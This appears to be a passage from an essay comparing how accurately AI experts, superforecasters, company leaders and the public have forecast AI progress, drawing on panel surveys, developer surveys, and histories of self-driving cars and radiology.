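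### A panel of 339 experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute started in June 2025, surveys its members every month and pays them more for accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

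The industry group should contain the most practitioners. Twenty of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 21 had worked on large models or were at other leading AI companies. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, who may see most failures through their students. Employees of the top laboratories made up 18 percent of the people invited but 8 percent of those who replied, so Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers extra weight.

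Industry staff often debug models, while economists rarely do. If seeing failures daily led people to forecast progress years later, the industry group should have expected less progress than the economists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four kinds of expert, and few were statistically significant. This is evidence against a large effect, though a modest one could have gone undetected. If answers typically vary by 25 percentage points, a comparison of 76 people with 68 will reliably detect a gap of about 12 points. For a comparison of the 20 people from the five leading companies with the economists, the gap would have to be about 18 points to be reliably detected.

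Experts expected more progress than the public did. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert forecast a best score of 75 percent by 2030, while the median member of the public forecast 50 percent. Experts thought AI would assist in 18 percent of US working hours by then, and the public thought 10 percent. Their forecasts still overlapped a great deal. On questions with a clear link to AI progress, a randomly chosen expert forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

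This counts against the dazzled-outsider claim, at least as a description of the average American. LEAP's public sample comes largely from people who had worked hard in earlier forecasting studies, and they spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, so someone who knows AI only from a few recordings might answer differently. But Murphy and colleagues found no consistent difference in how much progress was expected by members of the public who forecast well in other studies and those who forecast badly.

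### LEAP's early misses

Even the experts' forecasts were far too low for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best model to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

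The test is small, so that result looks more dramatic than it was. GPT-5.2's 33 percent means it solved five of the 15 problems. When the panel answered, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved four more problems than any single model had, but only two more than the four models had together. Todd gives a higher figure for the best score by the end of 2025, 53 percent, which would be a large rise from either baseline.

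The forecasts missed by even more on FrontierMath, which has many more problems. The best score rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, passing the experts' 75 percent forecast more than four years early. Only 23 percent of experts had expected a score of 90 percent or more by 2030.

The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. If the chance was the same every year, the median forecast implies about a 6 percent chance in the first year. AI appears to have solved one about a year after the panel's first surveys, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the solution.

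Murphy and colleagues also described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. They first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. Critics noticed that panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

To see why this matters, take a forecaster who thinks that 90 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 10 percent will choose it otherwise. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share is:

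90*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

An answer of 23 percent then corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent. Other assumptions about the panel give other probabilities, and some panellists probably answered the simpler question. The institute corrected its wording. Critics also objected that the slowest scenario still involved a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The 23 percent is therefore a poor measure of how far experts differ from company leaders, but the benchmark forecasts don't have this problem.

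### Superforecasters overtake the experts

By spring 2026 the order of the groups had changed. The panel forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks, at 80 percent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
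| Year when models can do eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Models had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That nearly matched the panel's forecasts for the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. To rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. To go from there to eight hours by the end of 2030, it would have to double only about every three years and three months. Even a straight line through the first two figures reaches eight hours in the second half of 2028, which is the superforecasters' date. So the median expert accepted the trend for the rest of the year and then expected a severe slowdown.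 These medians come from separate questions, and the median respondent may differ between them, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The public was furthest from the models and gave the latest date by seven years, which doesn't fit the claim that experts underestimate progress because they know the models too well. Naam's extrapolation from a general capability index, which is not a direct measurement, would put the best model well past eight hours by September 2026. That would make all three dates too late.

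These results seem to conflict with Todd's ranking, in which superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. But Todd scored forecasts from the preceding 18 months, many of them made in 2025, and superforecasters have since changed their views more than the other groups. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The survey defined AGI by performance in desk jobs. Assuming it arrives this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

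Superforecasters started behind and caught up, as good forecasters should after repeatedly missing in the same direction. Neither their distance from the models nor the experts' closeness to them seems to have kept the two groups from changing their views.

### Company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario

Todd expected fast progress, but some of his own forecasts for LEAP were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and they had passed that by the end of 2025. His forecast of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro was also too low, though it was well above the average of every group. His forecast that METR's time horizon at 80 percent success would be six hours by the end of 2026 looked about right in October.

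He attributes part of his error to treating progress in scores as linear, when doubling from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as doubling from 10 to 20. Anyone can make this mistake, whether or not they work in AI. He had corrected it by the end of 2025, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

Company leaders, by contrast, mostly overestimated the pace of progress, according to Todd, but not by much. Someone who assumed that whatever they predicted in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The leaders' record is weak evidence about the effect of seeing failures, because few chief executives spend much of their time debugging.

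The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that collects prominent predictions, gives a harsher score in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It marks three leaders' forecasts for 2025 as missed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code. Both assessments can be fair. The ledger gives the same mark to a forecast that came true three months late and one that is still far from coming true, and the prominent claims it selects are probably bolder than average. Todd's rule allows a six-month forecast to be up to a year late, and the ledger would count many such forecasts as misses.

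In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, correctly predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics, which hardly anyone else did at the time. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, called the forecast pure fantasy.

The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred, though by less than its first grading suggested. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated the real pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. At that pace, a development the scenario places two years away would take about 27 to 34 months. Todd notes that the scenario described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

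The scenario underestimated how quickly AI companies' revenue would grow. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue growth, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two had reached $100 billion by July.

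### Forecasts for 2025 that were nearly right

At least one group did not miss badly. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked its readers to forecast AI's progress over 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Seventy-three percent of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys did.

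| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

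The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while people were still answering. Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts good except on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. The errors look less lopsided when measured in odds of success. On Cybench, forecasters expected the odds to triple, but they rose more than eightfold. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming, forecasters expected nearly the same growth, but the odds rose by only about two-thirds. That forecast looks close in points because scores near the top of a test have little room to move.

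In explaining their low Cybench forecasts, some forecasters wrote mostly about how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The first reason resembles the proximity claim because it treats the difficulty of the tasks as evidence about timing, but the people who gave it may not have worked on cybersecurity.

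In one small case, people with AI experience forecast too much progress after a single striking success. Before o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percent below the eventual result. After o3 raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 in one step, the median of later forecasts was about 10 percent too high. Epoch AI's analyst overestimated by more, having thought that even 75 percent was a reasonable forecast.

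People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for the next twelve months than everyone else did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.01 and 0.06 respectively, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be chance.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but correcting it to about $6.4 billion and tripling it, as the more optimistic respondents did, still gives only $19 billion. People who were unusually confident in AI had underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They had also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

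Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same pattern of errors. Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. In 2026, the benchmark error went the other way. By early March, Cotra's January forecast of the time horizon on software tasks was clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

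Such reversals fit an observation that Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, made in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), where he invited readers to record their own forecasts. He wrote that people forget which things they once thought impossible, and which things they expected to be trivial that still don't work. Many people he talked to had very confident opinions about the future of AI, and he thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier. The AI Digest survey lets us check such confidence, because some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly underconfident. The share was 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue. Respondents were overconfident mainly on measures that rose faster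 than they predicted.

### Did the closer groups do worse?

The scored results so far line up as follows. "Mixed" means that a group contains both practitioners and people who only study the subject.

| Forecast | Group | Closeness to the work | Direction of error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score for June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | Distant | Too slow | 12.7% forecast, 50.3% reached |
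| Four AI tests, made in 2022 | Superforecasters | Distant | Too slow | Gave the outcomes a 9.7% chance on average |
| Four AI tests, made in 2022 | Domain experts | Mixed | Too slow | Gave the outcomes a 24.6% chance on average |
| FrontierMath for 2030 | Public | Distant | Too slow | 50% forecast, 94% reached by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath for 2030 | LEAP experts | Mixed | Too slow | 75% forecast, 94% reached by September 2026 |
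| LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026 | LEAP experts | Mixed | Too slow | 14% forecast, at least 33% reached within weeks |
| Four percentage-scored benchmarks for 2025 | AI Digest readers | Fairly close, mostly junior | Both | From 20 points too low to 7 too high |
| General pace since 2025 | Writers of *AI 2027* | Follow the field full time | Too fast | Real pace 70–90% of forecast |
| Various near-term claims | Company leaders | Inside the labs, seldom debugging | Slightly too fast | Events took one to three times as long |

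On scored questions about what AI can do that both a closer and a more distant group answered, the distant group usually predicted slower progress and was less accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if proximity made practitioners underestimate progress. The main exception is Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues in 2021, but nobody recorded their forecasts.

Comparisons between rows need more care than comparisons within one question. The AI Digest readers forecast one year ahead, while LEAP's experts forecast up to five, which leaves much more time for errors to grow. The readers also chose to take part because they cared about the subject. Nearly every "closer" group here is defined by its members' knowledge or employer, with no record of how many hours they spend on failing models. Within a group, people who mostly read new papers and people who mostly fix broken systems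 may pull the average in opposite directions.

The claim that outsiders are too easily impressed by AI also has little support on questions of capability, because the public expected less progress than occurred. It has more support on questions of practical usefulness. In METR's 2025 trial, economists expected AI tools to save experienced developers more time than the developers themselves expected, but the tools slowed the developers down.

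Some of the difference between good and bad forecasters may have little to do with how closely they work with the models. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits the best-known AI forecasters' record on capabilities to their willingness to believe a straight line on a logarithmic graph even when the result sounds like science fiction. The same people have done much worse on politics and culture, where such lines are rare. An engineer can draw that graph as easily as an economist can, and Todd's forecasts improved after he learned to read it.

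## Whether people who use AI more expect more of it

An engineer who works with AI all day sees more of both its failures and its successes than someone who uses it once a month, and she usually has a newer system. The proximity claim is based only on the failures. Surveys of users reflect opinions formed from the whole experience, although most of the questions are about today's systems, not how fast AI will improve.

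### Karpathy's four groups of users

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and once led AI work at Tesla, argued in two posts on X in 2026 that people disagree about AI largely because they are judging different systems. In April he described one group who had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before, laughed at its mistakes and based their opinion on that, and another who paid for the newest coding agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and used them professionally. Karpathy thought both groups were right about what they had seen. ChatGPT's voice mode got silly questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, while OpenAI's best coding agent could spend an hour reorganising a whole program.

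In October he divided the world into four groups, which InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) describes in detail:

| Group | People | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Have barely used a language model | About 6 billion | Almost nothing at first hand |
| Use free chatbots now and then | 1–2 billion | A better search engine and writing assistant |
| Use frontier models for technical work | About 20 million | Agents that finish complex projects from one request |
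| Have access to unreleased systems | About 5,000 | Thousands of agents working together for weeks |

凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) points out that these are Karpathy's own rough estimates. It also cites a Microsoft report that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, which is about a billion people and at the low end of Karpathy's range. Electronic receipts from a sample of American consumers show that 4.5 percent paid for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1 percent a year earlier. Some others have paid access through an employer, but most people who have an opinion about AI have probably never used its best version.

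If Karpathy is right, both claims rest on a mistaken assumption about what outsiders and practitioners see. Outsiders see plenty of failures, because clips of a chatbot's silly answers spread as easily as polished demonstrations, and the people with the most hands-on experience are the most impressed. Karpathy, who had been doubtful about AI agents a year earlier, joined Anthropic in May 2026, so he now has inside access and a financial interest.

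One of the three causes he gave for the gap is the size of the tasks people set. Suppose someone asks a model for 250 emails a year, each a hundredth as long as the tasks the model completes half the time. Under the rule for odds used earlier, the model gets two or three of them wrong a year. If the length of task it completes half the time doubles every six months, two years later it will get an email wrong about once in six years. She gets two or three more good emails a year and hardly notices. Over the same period, a programmer can start giving the model tasks 16 times as long.

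Karpathy also thinks models have improved unevenly. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. A computer can check a program by running tests on it, but scoring an essay or a piece of advice automatically is much harder. Customers also pay more for programming, so companies work harder on it.

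A survey of developers fits this. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), about 75 percent found AI useful for implementing software, but only 35 percent found it useful for communication. Differences in access can't easily explain the gap, because the same people answered both questions. But 46 percent didn't use AI for communication and had no plans to, so some of them may have a low opinion of a use they have hardly tried.

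The remaining cause is unequal access. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. Its self-reported knowledge cutoff was April 2024.

Someone who knows the true rate of progress but judges AI by a model two years behind the best will forecast every milestone two years too late, however fast that rate is. The error can be much larger if the product they use never gets a better model, because they then see no progress and may conclude that AI has stopped improving.

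### What developers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. Like the developers in METR's trial, most are not practitioners in the strict sense, but they often encounter AI's failures. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66 percent complained of answers that were almost right, and 45 percent said that debugging AI-written code took longer. Only 4 percent reported no problems.

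Developers who use AI more tend to view it more favourably. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62 percent of all respondents had a favourable view of AI tools, compared with 71 percent of daily users. If about 60 percent of respondents use AI daily, which seems likely from the other figures, slightly under half of the rest have a favourable view. The 2025 survey found a similar pattern. Developers who already used AI for most of a task had an average attitude above 5 on a six-point scale, whatever the task, while those who had ruled out AI for a task averaged 4 or less.

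There is less evidence on how trust in AI varies with use than on how favourable attitudes do. In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) reported in March, 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 people about AI agents in April, again found slightly weaker concerns among daily users.

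Job roles complicate this because software architects were among the heaviest users of agents, with 52 percent using them daily, but worried more than most about accuracy and security. Engineering managers worried less. This resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the most confident people are one step away from the technical work.

The 2025 survey also gives results by years of work experience:

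| Work experience | Use AI daily | Favourable view | Trust its accuracy | Distrust its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 56% | 63% | 34% | 43% |
| 5–10 years | 53% | 63% | 33% | 46% |
| Over 10 years | 47% | 60% | 31% | 47% |

Experienced developers trust AI slightly less than less experienced ones do, but probably not because they have seen it fail more. They use it less often, and someone who has programmed for 20 years has had modern AI tools for only the last few. They may trust it less because they hold code to a higher standard or have more to lose when it breaks.

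The gap between experience groups almost disappeared when developers rated AI on complex tasks. Among those who gave a rating, 48 percent of the least experienced and 49 percent of the most experienced called it bad or very poor. Differences between countries were much larger. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56 percent of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22 percent in Germany.

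The best support for the proximity claim in these surveys is that developers' views of AI worsened between 2024 and 2025, as more of them used it and met its failures. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI rose from 62 to 79 percent, while the share with a favourable view fell from 72 to 60 percent. Distrust of its accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent. Stack Overflow cautions that it added a neutral answer in 2025, which moved some responses. But a neutral answer should draw people away from distrust as well as from trust, so it can't explain the rise in distrust. The newcomers may explain part of the change, since people who adopt a tool late were probably less keen on it to begin with.

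The decline didn't continue in 2026, when 62 percent had a favourable view. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) also reports that trust rose from 31 to 87 percent, but this is because the question changed. The 87 percent includes 48 percent who trust AI output when they can easily verify it and 16 percent who trust it for low-risk work only. A developer who checks everything could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and counted as trusting in 2026 without changing her mind. Only 7 percent trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions.

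All these results come from volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Developers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site may be missing from the results.

None of these surveys compares how often people use AI with how capable they expect it to become. The closest is a 2025 question about which tasks developers planned to hand to AI over the next three to five years. Of the roughly 25,000 who ruled out at least one task, 76 percent ruled out deploying and monitoring software. These answers are plans rather than forecasts. An engineer may expect AI to become very good at running her company's servers and still refuse to let it, because she would be blamed if they went down.

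### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the second half of 2024, one of 1,013 AI experts and one of 5,410 American adults. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences, which covered policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some may never have debugged a model.

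| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

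The experts were slightly more worried than the public about AI giving people false information but far more positive about AI overall, so knowing about a technology's failures evidently doesn't stop people from being enthusiastic about it.

But these questions are mostly about whether AI will do good, not how fast it will improve. The questions about jobs come closest to a forecast of capability. The public was more likely than experts to expect fewer jobs overall, but experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. Employment also depends on laws, wages and what customers want, so neither answer shows which group expected AI to advance faster.

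### Access, selection and financial interest

Frontier-lab employees could predict earlier dates than the public even if the proximity claim is true. Suppose early access to new models makes their predicted date for a milestone four years earlier, the enthusiasm that drew them to the job makes it another two years earlier, and seeing failures makes it three years later. They would still predict the milestone three years earlier than the public does.

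To measure the effect of access, researchers could ask people which model they last used and compare only those who used the same one. Sudden disclosures offer another test. On 6 October 2026, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced after attempting about 4,000 research problems. Until then, some employees knew things about AI's mathematical ability that outsiders could only guess. If researchers had collected both groups' forecasts for mathematics before and after that date, and the gap between them had closed, that would suggest unequal access had caused it. A gap caused by seeing failures should have remained, because the announcement didn't change how many failures anyone saw at work.

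People who already believe in AI are more likely to work with it and to keep using it. This selection could even make failures appear to raise people's opinions of AI. Suppose 100 developers start using a tool every day, and 70 of them like it. Failures then change the minds of 20 of those 70, leaving 50 who like it and 50 who don't. If 35 of the unhappy developers stop using it daily, 65 daily users remain, and 77 percent of them like it. In a survey, daily users would have the best opinion of the tool, even though daily use had reduced the number of developers who like it from 70 to 50.

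Following the same people over time would help show how much of the gap comes from selection. An AI company could ask job applicants for forecasts before hiring any of them, then ask all of them again every year, including those it rejected and those who later left. If the people it hired were already more optimistic than the rejected applicants, selection explains at least that part of the gap. Any later change would have to come from something else, such as the work. Stack Overflow publishes individual survey answers without identifying information, so outside researchers can't follow a developer from one year to the next.

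Some differences in who joins a field, such as the sex ratio, are easier to adjust for than others. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. The overall figure for experts was 56 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent. The sex ratio therefore explains about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Pew can't adjust in the same way for how enthusiastic the experts were before they entered the field.

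Financial interest is the hardest of the three to isolate. Employees with shares in an AI company gain if investors expect rapid progress, and they may come to sincerely expect it themselves. Pew found that 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39 percent of experts at private companies. Who pays the experts could affect their views, but people who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities.

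Self-interest can also favour pessimism. A programmer who fears for her job has a reason to think AI is overrated. Stack Overflow sells companies access to answers written by people. When it announced in 2025 that trust in AI had fallen, its chief executive used the news to promote the company as a source of trusted human knowledge.

Researchers could measure how much of the optimism is salesmanship by paying people for accurate private forecasts. On the LEAP panel, which pays for accuracy, forecasts from people in the AI industry differed little from those of economists, and the public forecasts of company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. To detect bias in what employees sincerely believe, researchers could ask them for forecasts before and after they sell a large part of their shares. Their access and daily work would stay the same, so if they predicted later dates after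 selling, and colleagues who kept their shares did not, the most likely reason would be money. The employees would have to sell on a schedule set in advance, since people who choose to sell may already have become less optimistic.

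## Deployed systems and the forecasts that experience of failure got right

Some of the worst AI forecasts came from people who built AI systems. Herbert Simon helped write one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, in the mid-1950s. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who had built a learning machine from vacuum tubes in 1951, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

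Simon's deadline was 1985. Machines still can't do all human work, so his forecast was at least 41 years too fast.

Neither claim easily explains why Simon and Minsky were too optimistic. They must have seen their programs fail often, so if the proximity claim were right, they should have expected slow progress. The dazzled-outsider claim could explain excessive optimism, but Simon and Minsky were not outsiders. Two forecasts that became famous for being wrong can't show what early AI researchers usually expected, just as the Wright and Fermi stories can't show what inventors usually expect. They do show that building AI systems doesn't reliably make people cautious.

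However, nobody depended on those early programs. When the Logic Theorist couldn't prove a theorem, its developers were disappointed and tried something else. The best argument for listening to people who watch systems fail comes from systems that passengers, patients or customers depend on.

### Self-driving cars

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had, even late.

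Companies kept making such promises. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that its robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60. He had also wanted to open in six more cities that year, but Tesla opened in none of them.

Brooks, whose 2017 essay warned against inferring broad competence from one good performance, published dated forecasts of his own on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. These are some of them:

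| Event | Forecast made in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo operates in 14 cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes, in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | San Francisco had something close to this by the end of 2024 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
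| A robot takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, regular use not before 2028 | No convincing demonstration |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |

Brooks recalls that many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He now judges that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

Most of his forecasts only say that something will not happen before a certain year, which makes them easy to get right. Someone who said in 2018 that nothing on the list would happen before 2100 would have an excellent record so far, because an event that never happens counts as a success. But these forecasts are suited to testing whether proximity to failures makes practitioners underestimate progress, since they can be wrong only if progress is faster than predicted.

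Brooks may have made that mistake once, on self-driving cars. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count this as an error, because remote staff help the cars and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". Companies promised cars that needed no human help, and it is fair to hold them to that. But Brooks is judging his own forecast, and he chose this category years after making the forecast.

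The dispute depends partly on how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed it was every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator figures showing that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times from July to September, or about once every 200 miles. That count may leave out help given to moving cars, but it suggests that the cars need help much less often than Brooks thought. Waymo was completing about 357,000 rides a week in California by September.

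An average can hide the failures that matter most to a city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Based on the later California figures, staff help about 73 stopped cars an hour. If a thousand cars reached dark traffic signals in the same hour and each requested help once, the staff would have about 14 times as much work. A demonstration ride would never reveal this problem. Smaller power cuts hadn't revealed it either because, according to Waymo, its staff had coped with them.

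In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks already declared his forecast about 50 cities correct, reasoning that Waymo would grow from five cities to ten that year and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo had reached 14 cities by 2 September.

It had therefore added nine cities in eight months. If it continues at that rate, it will reach 50 in about May 2029, and Brooks will be right. If the number of cities instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach 50 in about July 2027, and he will be wrong. Every new city needs cars, depots and permits, so slower growth seems more likely to me than it would for a software company, but the forecast could still prove wrong.

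Brooks's forecasts about robots in homes have held up better. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's houses, and he expected that steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture would be too difficult for more ambitious robots for a long time. In 2018 he predicted no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. By mid-2026 nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks.

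### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten.

Ten years later, there are more radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that their number in the United States has grown by about 10 percent. The number enrolled with Medicare, the public insurer, rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Hospitals didn't follow the advice about training. They offered 1,449 training places in 2025, up from 1,090 in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase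 in training positions*. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and the average salary had reached $571,000.

Hinton was much closer to the truth about reading scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine, US regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

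Hospitals still employ radiologists partly because people and models miss different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of a model that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5 percent (0.05 × 0.10). The real benefit is smaller, since some nodules are hard for both, and radiologists sometimes overrule a model that is right. Another reason is legal, as Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading.

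Cheaper readings also lead doctors to order more scans. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans and half on related work, such as advising other doctors. If AI halves the reading time, each scan takes a quarter less of their time. Doctors would then have to order a third more scans to keep every radiologist busy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, although an ageing population and wider insurance cover also contributed.

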